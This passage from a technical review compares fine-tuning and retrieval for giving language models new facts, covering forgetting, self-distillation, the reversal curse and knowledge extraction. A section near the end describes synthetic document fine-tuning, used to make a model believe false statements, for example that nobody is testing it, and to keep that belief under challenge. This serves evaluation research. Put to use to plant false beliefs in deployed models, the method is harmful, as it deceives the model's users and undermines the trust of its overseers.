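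P(forget Milan) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ), with S = Σ ρⱼ²

Here m is Italy's lead over the nearest rival before fine-tuning, ρⱼ is the overlap between Milan's key and the key of new fact j, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their similarity to the old ones and the learning rate, and decrease with the lead.

The prediction that facts with a smaller lead lose more accuracy has mixed support. In the small Qwen model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts, where the lead should be small, fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for HighlyKnown facts. MaybeKnown facts also lost more in the models with 7 and 8 billion weights. But the copy of PaLM 2 that Gekhman and colleagues trained only on Unknown questions lost more on HighlyKnown questions (40 points) than on MaybeKnown ones (16 points).

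A more serious problem is that the formula for S makes the wrong prediction when given the measured similarities. Ten thousand city-like names give 10,000 × 0.71², or about 5,000, and a million identifiers give 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. The formula therefore predicts far more forgetting from the identifiers, but in the experiments they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. A plausible fix is to assume that nearly any two inputs to a language model have a similarity of around 0.45, and that only similarity above this baseline does lasting harm. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to rank conditions.

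The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but they moved during training. In the first epoch, the model's representations of held-out subjects drifted about 5% from their original directions, whatever the model was learning. The drift then stayed at that level when the new names were identifiers, but rose to about 11% when they were city-like. So new facts can disturb old ones through the keys as well as through the memory.

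### Teaching the format without the facts

If learning new facts damages old ones, a model that can't store new facts should keep its old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tried to produce such a model by training only some of its weights. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Earlier research had found much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan's team trained Qwen on their earlier mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown questions while freezing one type of layer.

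| Weights that training could change | Known answers right | Unknown answers learned | Held-out answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, trained on Known questions only | 99.9% | not taught | 95.8% |

When only its attention layers were trained, the model learned to answer in the required format but learned almost none of the new facts. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal stored knowledge while adding almost none, even when half of the examples contain unfamiliar facts. Training only the feed-forward layers damaged the model's old knowledge as much as training all the layers.

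The division between attention layers that learn format and feed-forward layers that learn facts is only approximate. When the researchers trained only one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 8.6% of the Unknown answers and kept 91.8% accuracy on held-out facts. When they trained another part instead, it learned 24.2% and kept 88.3%. Across all these versions, accuracy on old facts fell as the number of new facts rose. In the larger Qwen and Llama models, training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the four sets of weights in those layers.

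### Learning new facts while keeping the old answers

Freezing is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises a model for drifting away from its own earlier predictions. They trained the model on Known questions for one epoch, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. Then they continued training on all the questions with the loss

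L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the answers. At each word, L_distill compares the teacher's probabilities with those of the model in training, the student:

L_distill = τ² × KL( softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ) ), averaged over the words

The z values are the raw scores each model gives every possible next word, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The temperature τ controls how much the comparison concentrates on the most likely words. They set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

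Accuracy on held-out facts then fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown answers. A teacher copied and frozen before the first epoch slowed the learning of new facts and gave the worst accuracy on old ones, probably because that teacher hadn't yet learned the format.

The penalty applies to the model's predictions and lets the weights change freely. Methods that restrict the weights directly did much worse in the same test.

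| Method, at its best setting | Held-out answers right | Unknown answers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Shrinking all weights during training (weight decay) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, with heavier penalties on important weights | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

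The associative-memory picture explains this difference. A limit on the weights treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not they affect a key that overlaps with Milan's. A penalty on predictions opposes the shift in competing answers' scores that causes forgetting. In a test with invented places, penalising changes to only the 76 words the teacher rated most likely at each position worked nearly as well as penalising changes to all words, while penalising changes to 76 random words had no effect.

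Self-distillation probably also teaches the new facts less firmly. With λ and τ both at 1, the loss on a single word is lowest when the student gives the correct answer a probability of (1 + q)/2, where q is the teacher's probability for it. For an unfamiliar fact q is near zero, so the student's probability settles at about one half, and the result is similar at a temperature of 0.5. One half is enough to make the answer the model's first choice, so it counts as correct in the accuracy test. These accuracy figures don't measure how well such facts survive later training, or whether the model can recall them when questions are worded differently.

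The two remedies also worked on the Alpaca instructions. Final accuracy on held-out facts was 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% after training only the attention layers. Another model compared the responses with reference answers and preferred the responses 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% of the time, respectively. These differences are small for a test of 229 facts and 200 instructions.

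Marek and colleagues found that a similar penalty protects more than facts. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and applied the KL penalty to text the model had generated from an empty prompt. This almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues' version protects old facts even though the model never sees them during training, and the only similar text it sees is the fine-tuning questions. The protection apparently spreads through the same overlap that lets a new fact disturb an old one.

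### Attention to names

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in a different part of the model. Qwen 2.5 had seen biographies of 2,000 of their 3,000 invented people, and the researchers reserved half of those 2,000 for testing. In each of four runs, they replaced all the familiar questions about one attribute with unfamiliar ones.

| Attribute with only unfamiliar questions | Accuracy on it for familiar people, before and after the replacement | Accuracy on real-world questions (19.9% without unfamiliar ones) |
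|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% → 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% → 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Subject of study | 51.9% → 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% → 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the other three attributes changed by at most about 3 points, since the model still practised familiar questions about them.

They then measured how much attention the model paid to the person's name when it produced the first word of an answer. As the share of unfamiliar people in the training data rose, the model paid less attention to names and more to the rest of the question, and its accuracy fell. To test whether the shift in attention contributes to the damage, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. The penalty reduced the damage on both the affected attribute and the real-world questions.

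This finding makes part of the habit explanation plausible again. At first, a stranger's name gives the model no usable information, so a model trained on strangers may learn to ignore names and give a typical answer for that kind of question. That would be a habit of answering without grounds, but only for that kind of question.

Some evidence suggests that attention is not the main cause. Zucchet and colleagues traced the loss in their biography models mostly to the feed-forward layers, and found little change in attention patterns. Kaplan and colleagues' model forgot just as much when its attention weights were frozen, though its attention patterns could still have shifted because the inputs to those layers changed. The penalty that Dang and colleagues used also lowered accuracy by 3.7% even when all the training questions were familiar, apparently because training on familiar facts normally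 increases attention to names.

They also studied how damage spreads between tasks by training a model on reasoning tasks about unfamiliar people, such as deciding whether somebody's birth year is odd, and testing it on altered versions of each task.

| Test task, compared with the task about unfamiliar people | Overlap in wording | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1.00 | 25.6% |
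| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9% |

The wording made a large difference and the meaning a small one, which suggests a correction to Kaplan and colleagues' term "semantic overlap". The name Bergadena has no meaning. It resembles the names of real cities because it is spelled like them, and the model represents it similarly.

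### Harm to unrelated questions

The best evidence for a general habit had been that Gekhman and colleagues found harm on kinds of question absent from training, such as who founded an organisation.

Interference can also explain this result. "Where is Benedict located?" and "Who founded Science of Mind?" are both short questions about a named subject, and the model processes them through the same weights, so some overlap is likely even between unrelated facts. Interference also explains why the harm was smaller than on the kinds of question in the training set, whereas a fully general habit would be just as strong on questions about founders. The benefit of familiar examples shrank too. In the regressions, the coefficient for fitted Known questions was 7.3 for the kinds in training and 3.2 for the others.

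This doesn't prove that interference caused the spread. Kaplan and colleagues' invented places all concerned a single kind of fact, so their experiments are little help in judging how far damage spreads from one kind to another. Repeating the test with identifiers as the new names and founders as the test questions would help separate the two explanations, because interference should cause almost no harm there and a general habit should cause some. For now, interference explains more of the damage to facts the model knew well, and Kang and colleagues' experiments remain good evidence that models learn how to handle unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples they trained on.

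One result fits the interference explanation poorly. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each new update to Qwen3 to act on different directions from the earlier ones. The penalty cut the overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on questions about earlier facts was 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the penalty, too small a gain to establish an improvement. However, the overlap was below 1% to begin with, so there was little to remove.

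### Are the damaged facts erased?

A fact may still be in a model's weights after the model stops giving it as its top answer. Dang and colleagues found evidence for this with a method they call KnownPatch, which trains a model on unfamiliar people and then, at the end of training, on a small batch of familiar people. When the batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same data in random order worked much less well. The test people appeared in neither part of the data, so their facts must have stayed in the weights throughout. The method also helped with attributes that the final batch didn't cover.

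Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate hidden facts from erased ones more directly. They pretrained a small Transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, giving each group a separate half of the possible answers. Then they fine-tuned it only on new people whose answers came from B's half. The model quickly stopped answering questions about group A correctly. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy on A partly recovered, although it never saw A again. That accuracy then declined slowly and did not recover.

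A simple model reproduces this sequence. Each fact has a key with a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is the shared part, eᵢ is particular to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The particular parts barely overlap, so the overlap between any two keys is about α. Training on new facts therefore pushes the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, the push favours that half, and its tokens come to outrank A's answers, but the order of A's answers relative to each other hardly changes.

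The push later reverses because every Transformer normalises its internal states, rescaling each to a fixed length, so a large shared component leaves less room for the part that identifies a particular fact. This hurts performance on the new facts once the model has learned them individually, so training shrinks the shared component and A's answers reappear. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow, lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the Transformer's answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

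They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned it on new facts and tracked its accuracy on real facts that it had answered correctly before. When the new facts concerned invented people with random employers and cities, accuracy on the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they concerned real products with unfamiliar manufacturers, it never recovered. A product's name hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the shared push keeps helping the model with the new facts and training doesn't undo it. When the researchers removed only the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, most of the old answers returned in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but the edited model still knew more old facts than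 the unedited model had when its accuracy on new facts was the same.

The shared push may also explain why a million identifiers did so little harm in Kaplan and colleagues' test. A baseline similarity among all names would move every old fact together and leave most of them in the right order.

It is less clear how much of the forgetting in PaLM 2 and Qwen is recoverable in this way. Palit and colleagues chose new facts whose answers didn't coincide with the old ones, while the places in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments took their countries from the same list as the held-out facts. The held-out facts therefore resemble group B, whose answers came from the same half as the new facts. Group B's answers eroded steadily, and removing the shared change barely helped. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the representations of held-out subjects moved relative to one another rather than only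 shifting together, which Palit and colleagues associate with lasting loss. Running WikiProfile's passage-completion test on the forgotten facts before and after fine-tuning would check this directly.

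## How does teaching a fact by fine-tuning compare with supplying it in the prompt?

Interference and forgetting both come from changing a model's weights, so a developer can avoid them by putting the new fact in the prompt instead. Choosing what to include is hard, because a company may have thousands of documents and can't know in advance what a user will ask. Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, addresses this with a program that looks up relevant passages for each question and adds them to the prompt.

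### How retrieval works

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, describe a simple version. The program cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model, which is a separate network, converts each passage b into a list of numbers E(b), called its embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question q, the same embedding model converts the question, and the program scores every passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

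score(q, b) = E(q) · E(b)

Suppose the lists had only three numbers (real ones have hundreds or more) and "Where is Benedict located?" became (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A passage about Benedict with the embedding (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) would score 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. A passage about Science of Mind with the embedding (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) would score 0.30. The program takes the K passages with the highest scores, joins them to the front of the question, and gives the combined text to the language model M:

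answer = M(b₁ ‖ b₂ ‖ … ‖ b_K ‖ q)

The sign ‖ means joining texts end to end. The model then answers as if the user had pasted in the passages.

Keeping facts outside the weights has practical advantages. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) says that updating weights is expensive and that it's hard to trace the source of a fact stored in them. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents the vendor did not train on. The review also warns that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it.

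### Events after the training data ended

To compare retrieval with fine-tuning on new facts, Ovadia and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote four-option multiple-choice questions, each from a single passage, and 910 remained after a manual check. A model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability.

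This study fine-tuned the models by continuing their pretraining on the articles. They learned to predict the articles' text and never trained on questions and answers. One version of each model trained only on the original articles, and another also trained on ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage.

| Model (7 billion weights) | No new information | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on the articles | Fine-tuned with paraphrases |
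|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

All three models scored above the 25% expected from random guessing, even with no information about the events. Ovadia and colleagues explain this with examples. One question asked about a key issue behind the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, and the wrong options included cafeteria food and the colour scheme of the factories. Another asked which event of 2021 people had compared to the New York floods of September 2023, and only one of the four hurricanes listed happened in 2021. A model that could work out 31% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 48%, the same as Mistral. So nearly a third of the questions, in effect, did not test whether Mistral had learned about the events.

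A better way to compare the methods is to ask how much of the gain from retrieval fine-tuning achieved:

share of the gap closed = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (score with retrieval − original score)

Training on the articles closed 6% of the gap for Mistral, and adding paraphrases closed 27%. Llama 2 got worse when it trained on the articles alone, falling below chance. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models.

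The comparison favours retrieval in that a suitable passage always existed, because GPT-4 wrote every question from a passage in the collection. The fine-tuned models also trained for at most five epochs, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments PaLM 2 had learned few unfamiliar facts by then. But slow learning explains only part of the gap. The training loss dropped sharply after every epoch, so the models were memorising the articles, but they didn't become much better at answering questions about them.

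Combining the two methods didn't help either. With retrieval, Mistral scored 87.5% before fine-tuning and 81.0% after training on the articles. Llama 2 fell from 58.5% to 32.6%.

### Rewriting the documents

If ten paraphrases help, more might close the gap. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 40 rewrites of each of 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions about each article. The model was a chat version of Llama 2 whose training data ended in 2022. It wrote its own answers, which another model graded, so it couldn't benefit from implausible multiple-choice options.

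Training on the original articles helped a little. Adding rewrites of them raised accuracy further, and accuracy rose fastest when the rewrites were of different kinds. The best method used four prompts, which asked for a version a toddler could understand, a Wikipedia-style version, a version in terse and difficult language, and a set of questions and answers. It scored nearly as well as Llama 2 did with the best-matching article retrieved for it. Without the questions and answers, the score fell to about the level of a weaker form of retrieval that supplied five short passages instead of a whole article. Some of that drop may be due to contamination, since GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and many of the rewrites. Results were about as good when Llama 2 wrote its own rewrites, so a developer does not need a stronger model to write them.

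Abonizio and colleagues also tested the models on seven unrelated benchmarks. A small amount of training improved the scores, but they tended to fall as the amount of training text grew. Retrieval scored lower on these benchmarks than nearly all the trained models, because the program put a news article in front of every question, relevant or not. This result is a reason not to retrieve for every question, but it isn't a reason to reject retrieval in general, because a program can check whether a passage is relevant before adding it.

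### Training on questions and answers

Continued pretraining teaches answers only indirectly, through documents, while supervised fine-tuning can train a model on the answers themselves, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, used supervised fine-tuning on twelve models with between 80 million and 11 billion weights. For each subject in their tests, they had a language model write question-answer pairs for training from the summary at the top of the subject's Wikipedia page. In the retrieval condition, the models instead received the summary in the prompt. The table gives the results on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, many about obscure subjects.

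| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Given the summary | Fine-tuned and given the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 (1.6 billion weights) | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 chat (8 billion) | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning closed 16% of the gap between Mistral's original score and its score with the correct summary in the prompt, and almost none of Llama 3's. The generated training pairs may have missed some of the facts that the test asked about, which would lower the fine-tuned scores. A real system also can't supply the correct summary every time. A real search program ranked the right page first for only 59% of PopQA questions, but Mistral still scored 60.1% with its results, about twice its fine-tuned score. Results were similar on EntityQuestions, the source of Gekhman and colleagues' facts, where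 Mistral scored 25.8% originally, 34.0% after fine-tuning and 68.6% with the summary. Retrieval helped most on the least popular subjects, which models are least likely to know.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They built over 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024, each meant to require more than one piece of information. Mistral scored 27.6% with no help, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same for two versions of Llama 2.

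By the measure used above, supervised fine-tuning closed 142% of the gap, which suggests that training supplied something besides the facts in the passages. One likely source is similarity between the training and test questions. Yang and colleagues wrote them with different language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, but from the same passages, so many test questions may closely resemble training questions, as Lewis and colleagues found in Natural Questions. Another likely source is the extra output layer that Yang and colleagues trained to choose among the options. A model trained this way can learn what a correct option usually looks like, whereas the models with retrieval had to predict the letter of the answer after three examples. Supervised fine-tuning produced similarly high scores on an older set of science questions that did not concern recent events (80.6% for Mistral on physics, against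 35.4% originally). Training another copy on questions about other events would measure how much of the gain came from learning the task, but Yang and colleagues did not do this.

Their continued pretraining closed 12% of Mistral's gap, which agrees with the earlier results. Fine-tuning can therefore match retrieval if the training data contains the facts in many forms, including some close to the eventual questions. Otherwise retrieval does much better. None of these comparisons used a model with more than about 11 billion weights, and larger models may learn more from each document.

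### Answers that survive only in the trained wording

A high score on a trained question doesn't show that the model can use the fact in other ways. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *FineTuneBench* using the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell. They trained the models on questions about news from September 2024 and about invented people, each with a weight, height, age, job, favourite colour and home city. They then asked the models altered versions of these questions.

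| Test of three OpenAI models | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained wording | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people, trained wording | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Yes-or-no question about one person, before → after training | 38% → 45% | 63% → 54% | 57% → 61% |
| Comparison of two people, before → after training | 37% → 30% | 35% → 29% | 34% → 39% |

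Through fine-tuning, GPT-4o learned that someone called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, but it answered no when asked whether Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds. It also learned the temperature at the start of a baseball game on 8 September 2024, but gave the same temperature when Wu and colleagues changed the date to a future year. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash memorised very little in the same tests, answering at most 5% of the trained news and people questions correctly.

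Wu and colleagues used the services' default settings and trained on each fact in only one wording, as a typical customer might, so other methods might work better. They tried training on whole statements and on sentences with the answer blanked out, but neither improved on plain question-answer pairs. They did not test retrieval.

### The reversal curse

The clearest difference between a trained fact and a prompted one appears when a question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about them. Some sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, each written in 30 paraphrases that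 kept the same order. A third set of celebrities appeared in both orders, so that the model had a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name for 96.7% of new questions that also put the description first. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the names of the same people and asked for the descriptions, it got 0.1% right. For people whose names came first in training, it got 50.0% right when the question gave the name and 0.0% when the question gave the description. The 50.0% figure is low partly because a whole description is hard to reproduce word for word.

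After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when prompted with the description. Larger models, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 documents made no difference.

GPT-3 models, even one with only 350 million weights, could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it through training. Berglund and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 a statement in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order. Accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight tests and 96.7% in the other.

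The associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues use to explain interference can explain this as well. Training on a sentence that puts Barrington's name first adds an entry that links her name, as the key, to the film, as the answer:

ΔW ∝ u_film k_Barringtonᵀ

Answering who directed the film requires the entry u_Barrington k_filmᵀ, which has the film as its key. Training never adds this entry because the model never has to predict the name from the film. When the fact is in the prompt, both names are present as text, and the model can attend from either one to the other.

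Some evidence supports this account's prediction that the training objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks instead of only continuing a text. On a reversed test, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. A fine-tuning method designed to avoid the problem raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once backwards with names left intact. With the same total computation, these models did far better than ordinary ones on reversed questions.

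Berglund and colleagues also found the asymmetry in facts GPT-4 already knew. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. This test is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. Calderon and colleagues later tested GPT-5 on Wikipedia facts and found a much smaller gap. Pretraining data contain many popular facts in both orders, whereas a fine-tuning set usually contains only the order its author wrote.

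### Facts that a model can recite but not answer questions about

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, examined a more extreme failure. They pretrained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, covering each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half, who had appeared only in the pretraining biographies.

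When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, accuracy on the other half was close to zero. The model could reproduce the biographies but could not answer questions about them, even with a larger model, longer pretraining or different fine-tuning settings. Accuracy improved greatly when pretraining included several differently worded biographies per person or shuffled the sentences.

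To find out why, they trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, the hidden state at the person's name already contained their university, employer and other details. In models trained on a single fixed biography of each person, those details were instead spread over the other words of the text, so the model could produce an employer only after processing the preceding sentences. A question contains the name but not those sentences, so the model can't give the employer.

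Fine-tuning in this experiment could only reveal facts, because it never mentioned the people in the test. Its failure shows that weights can hold a fact that fine-tuning on other facts doesn't bring out. Some of the facts SliCK labelled Unknown might have been in PaLM 2's weights in the same unusable form. It is harder to judge how common this is in real models, because real pretraining data describes most well-known subjects in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewriting the biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, made the facts about everyone else easier to extract. Real models are trained on thousands of varied accounts of famous people, so they should have the same advantage when trained on a single account of an obscure person.

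The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person still had only one biography. With more realistic biographies written by a Llama model, it correctly answered 77.7%. They conclude that rewriting rare but important documents before or during pretraining is better than trying to fix the problem afterwards.

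Their result also helps to explain the comparisons with retrieval. Ovadia and colleagues' models reduced their loss on the news articles but barely improved at answering questions about them, and training on paraphrases helped. We would expect this pattern if a model memorises an article as a string of words.

### Drawing conclusions from new facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods more directly by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then tested whether the model gave the correct statement a higher probability than the alternatives.

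In tests on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, Gemini was almost always right about reversed facts when it had all the documents in its prompt. After fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names that had been answers during training. In a test of syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp), fine-tuning beat chance by some margin, but supplying the facts in the prompt worked much better.

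A larger test used 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties, arranged in a hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a made-up word, so that Gemini couldn't rely on what it knew about real animals, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller in this test. Fine-tuning beat chance on reversed facts, probably because other statements in the articles also supported the right answer. For instance, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings could use either fact to conclude that an eagle is a bird.

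To close the gap between the two methods, Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model with the training documents, asked it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the reversed celebrity facts, and better in many of the other tests. The added sentences contained no new information, since a model had derived them from the original documents, but they put the information into a form that a model could learn in training and use to answer questions. This is the same remedy as rewriting, except that it also adds conclusions drawn from the documents.

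The size of these differences is uncertain. The experiments used one model, and made-up words seem to make reasoning over a long prompt harder, so the prompt's advantage may be larger with ordinary names. On the largest datasets, Gemini also did worse with more documents in the prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues gave it only an eighth of the documents.

### Training a model on thousands of documents about one fact

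Some researchers take rewriting much further because they want a model to treat a false statement as true. For example, they may want it to believe that nobody is testing it, so they can see how it would then behave. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they have a language model generate thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the statement were true, then fine-tune the target model on them.

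*Believe It or Not* (2025) compares fine-tuning on synthetic documents with prompting and with editing a model's weights directly. Only the synthetic documents produced a belief that held up in related questions, under challenge and in the model's internal states. The documents worked well when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Their realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of their source hardly mattered.

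In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared supplying facts in the prompt with teaching them by fine-tuning. For each of 25 false facts, they fine-tuned a copy of the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 10,000 documents. They gave the original model the same facts in its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source.

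The original model scored near zero on this measure. It often went along with a fact in the prompt but nearly always said where the fact came from. The copies trained on documents stated the fact as their own knowledge, used it in estimates several steps removed from it, and kept to it more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the models' intermediate states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model dealt with a false fact from the prompt, and much less often when a trained copy repeated the fact it had learned.

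Whether the trained copies did better depends on the purpose. Someone staging a situation for a test needs the model to stop treating the fact as a claim in a document, but most users of a retrieval system would prefer an answer that names its source. The training also made the copies worse at telling real things, such as rivers and minerals, from invented ones.

Sutradhar and Roger then tried to get the effect of training without repeating it for every fact. They fine-tuned a single model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. When they put a fact there that the training had not included, the model treated it as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model and 65% for a version trained on 100 facts. The new facts came entirely from the prompt, so training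 had changed only how the model used them. The resulting belief was still weaker under pressure than one instilled by 10,000 documents, but the model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### Retrieval as a control

Retrieval is also a useful control in experiments on what a model knows. If a model fails a question but answers it correctly when the right passage is in the prompt, it evidently understood the question and could answer in the required form. It failed earlier because it lacked the fact or couldn't access it. Retrieval raised Mistral's accuracy on recent events from 48.1% to 87.5%, which rules out a lack of ability as the main reason for the original failures.

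Supplying the facts in the prompt is just as informative a control when the model still fails. In one of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the documents gave only the larger category that a category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else about it. The model did badly after fine-tuning and hardly better with the documents in the prompt. Because it couldn't draw the conclusions even from facts it could read, its poor score after fine-tuning is not evidence that training failed to store the facts.

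For the control to work, the question must require the model to use the fact in the same way in both conditions. Copying "189 pounds" out of a passage is easier than deciding whether Zihipel is heavier than someone else. A wrong or irrelevant passage can also mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly, so researchers should supply a passage that they know contains the answer. Soudani and colleagues aimed to do this, but some of their Wikipedia summaries didn't contain the answer, which partly explains why no model reached 100%.

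A control that supplies the fact in the prompt can't show whether the model lacked the fact or had stored it but couldn't retrieve it. A model that had memorised Anya Forger's biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's single fixed form would fail a question about her employer and succeed once it saw the biography, and so would a model that had never read about her. Separating the two cases requires a cue that doesn't contain the answer, such as the unfinished passages in WikiProfile. The same ambiguity appears on a small scale in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on school subjects, where the models had probably seen much of the material in pretraining. Retrieval raised Mistral's anatomy score from 55.6% to 68.1%, but the passages may have supplied facts that Mistral lacked or helped it retrieve ones it had stored.

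Repeating the control after fine-tuning can reveal a different kind of damage, a loss of the ability to use information in the prompt. Soudani and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of StableLM2 on their question-answer pairs. The model gained some facts, as its accuracy on PopQA without a passage rose from 17.0% to 25.7%, but its accuracy with the correct summary in the prompt fell from 76.1% to 32.5%. When they used LoRA instead, accuracy with the summary rose to 82.1%. Testing only without passages would have favored the fully fine-tuned model.

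## What evidence would show that training revealed knowledge rather than taught it?

Putting a fact in the prompt shows whether a model can use it. When a fine-tuned model gives the right answer without the fact in its prompt, researchers must still determine whether training taught it the answer. They can test the model on facts that training never mentioned, limit how many weights training may change, measure how many bits of information training added, or sample the model many times before fine-tuning to see whether it could already produce the answer. Isolated facts are good for testing these methods because it is usually clear whether training taught or revealed them. Training mostly teaches Unknown facts and can only reveal HighlyKnown ones.

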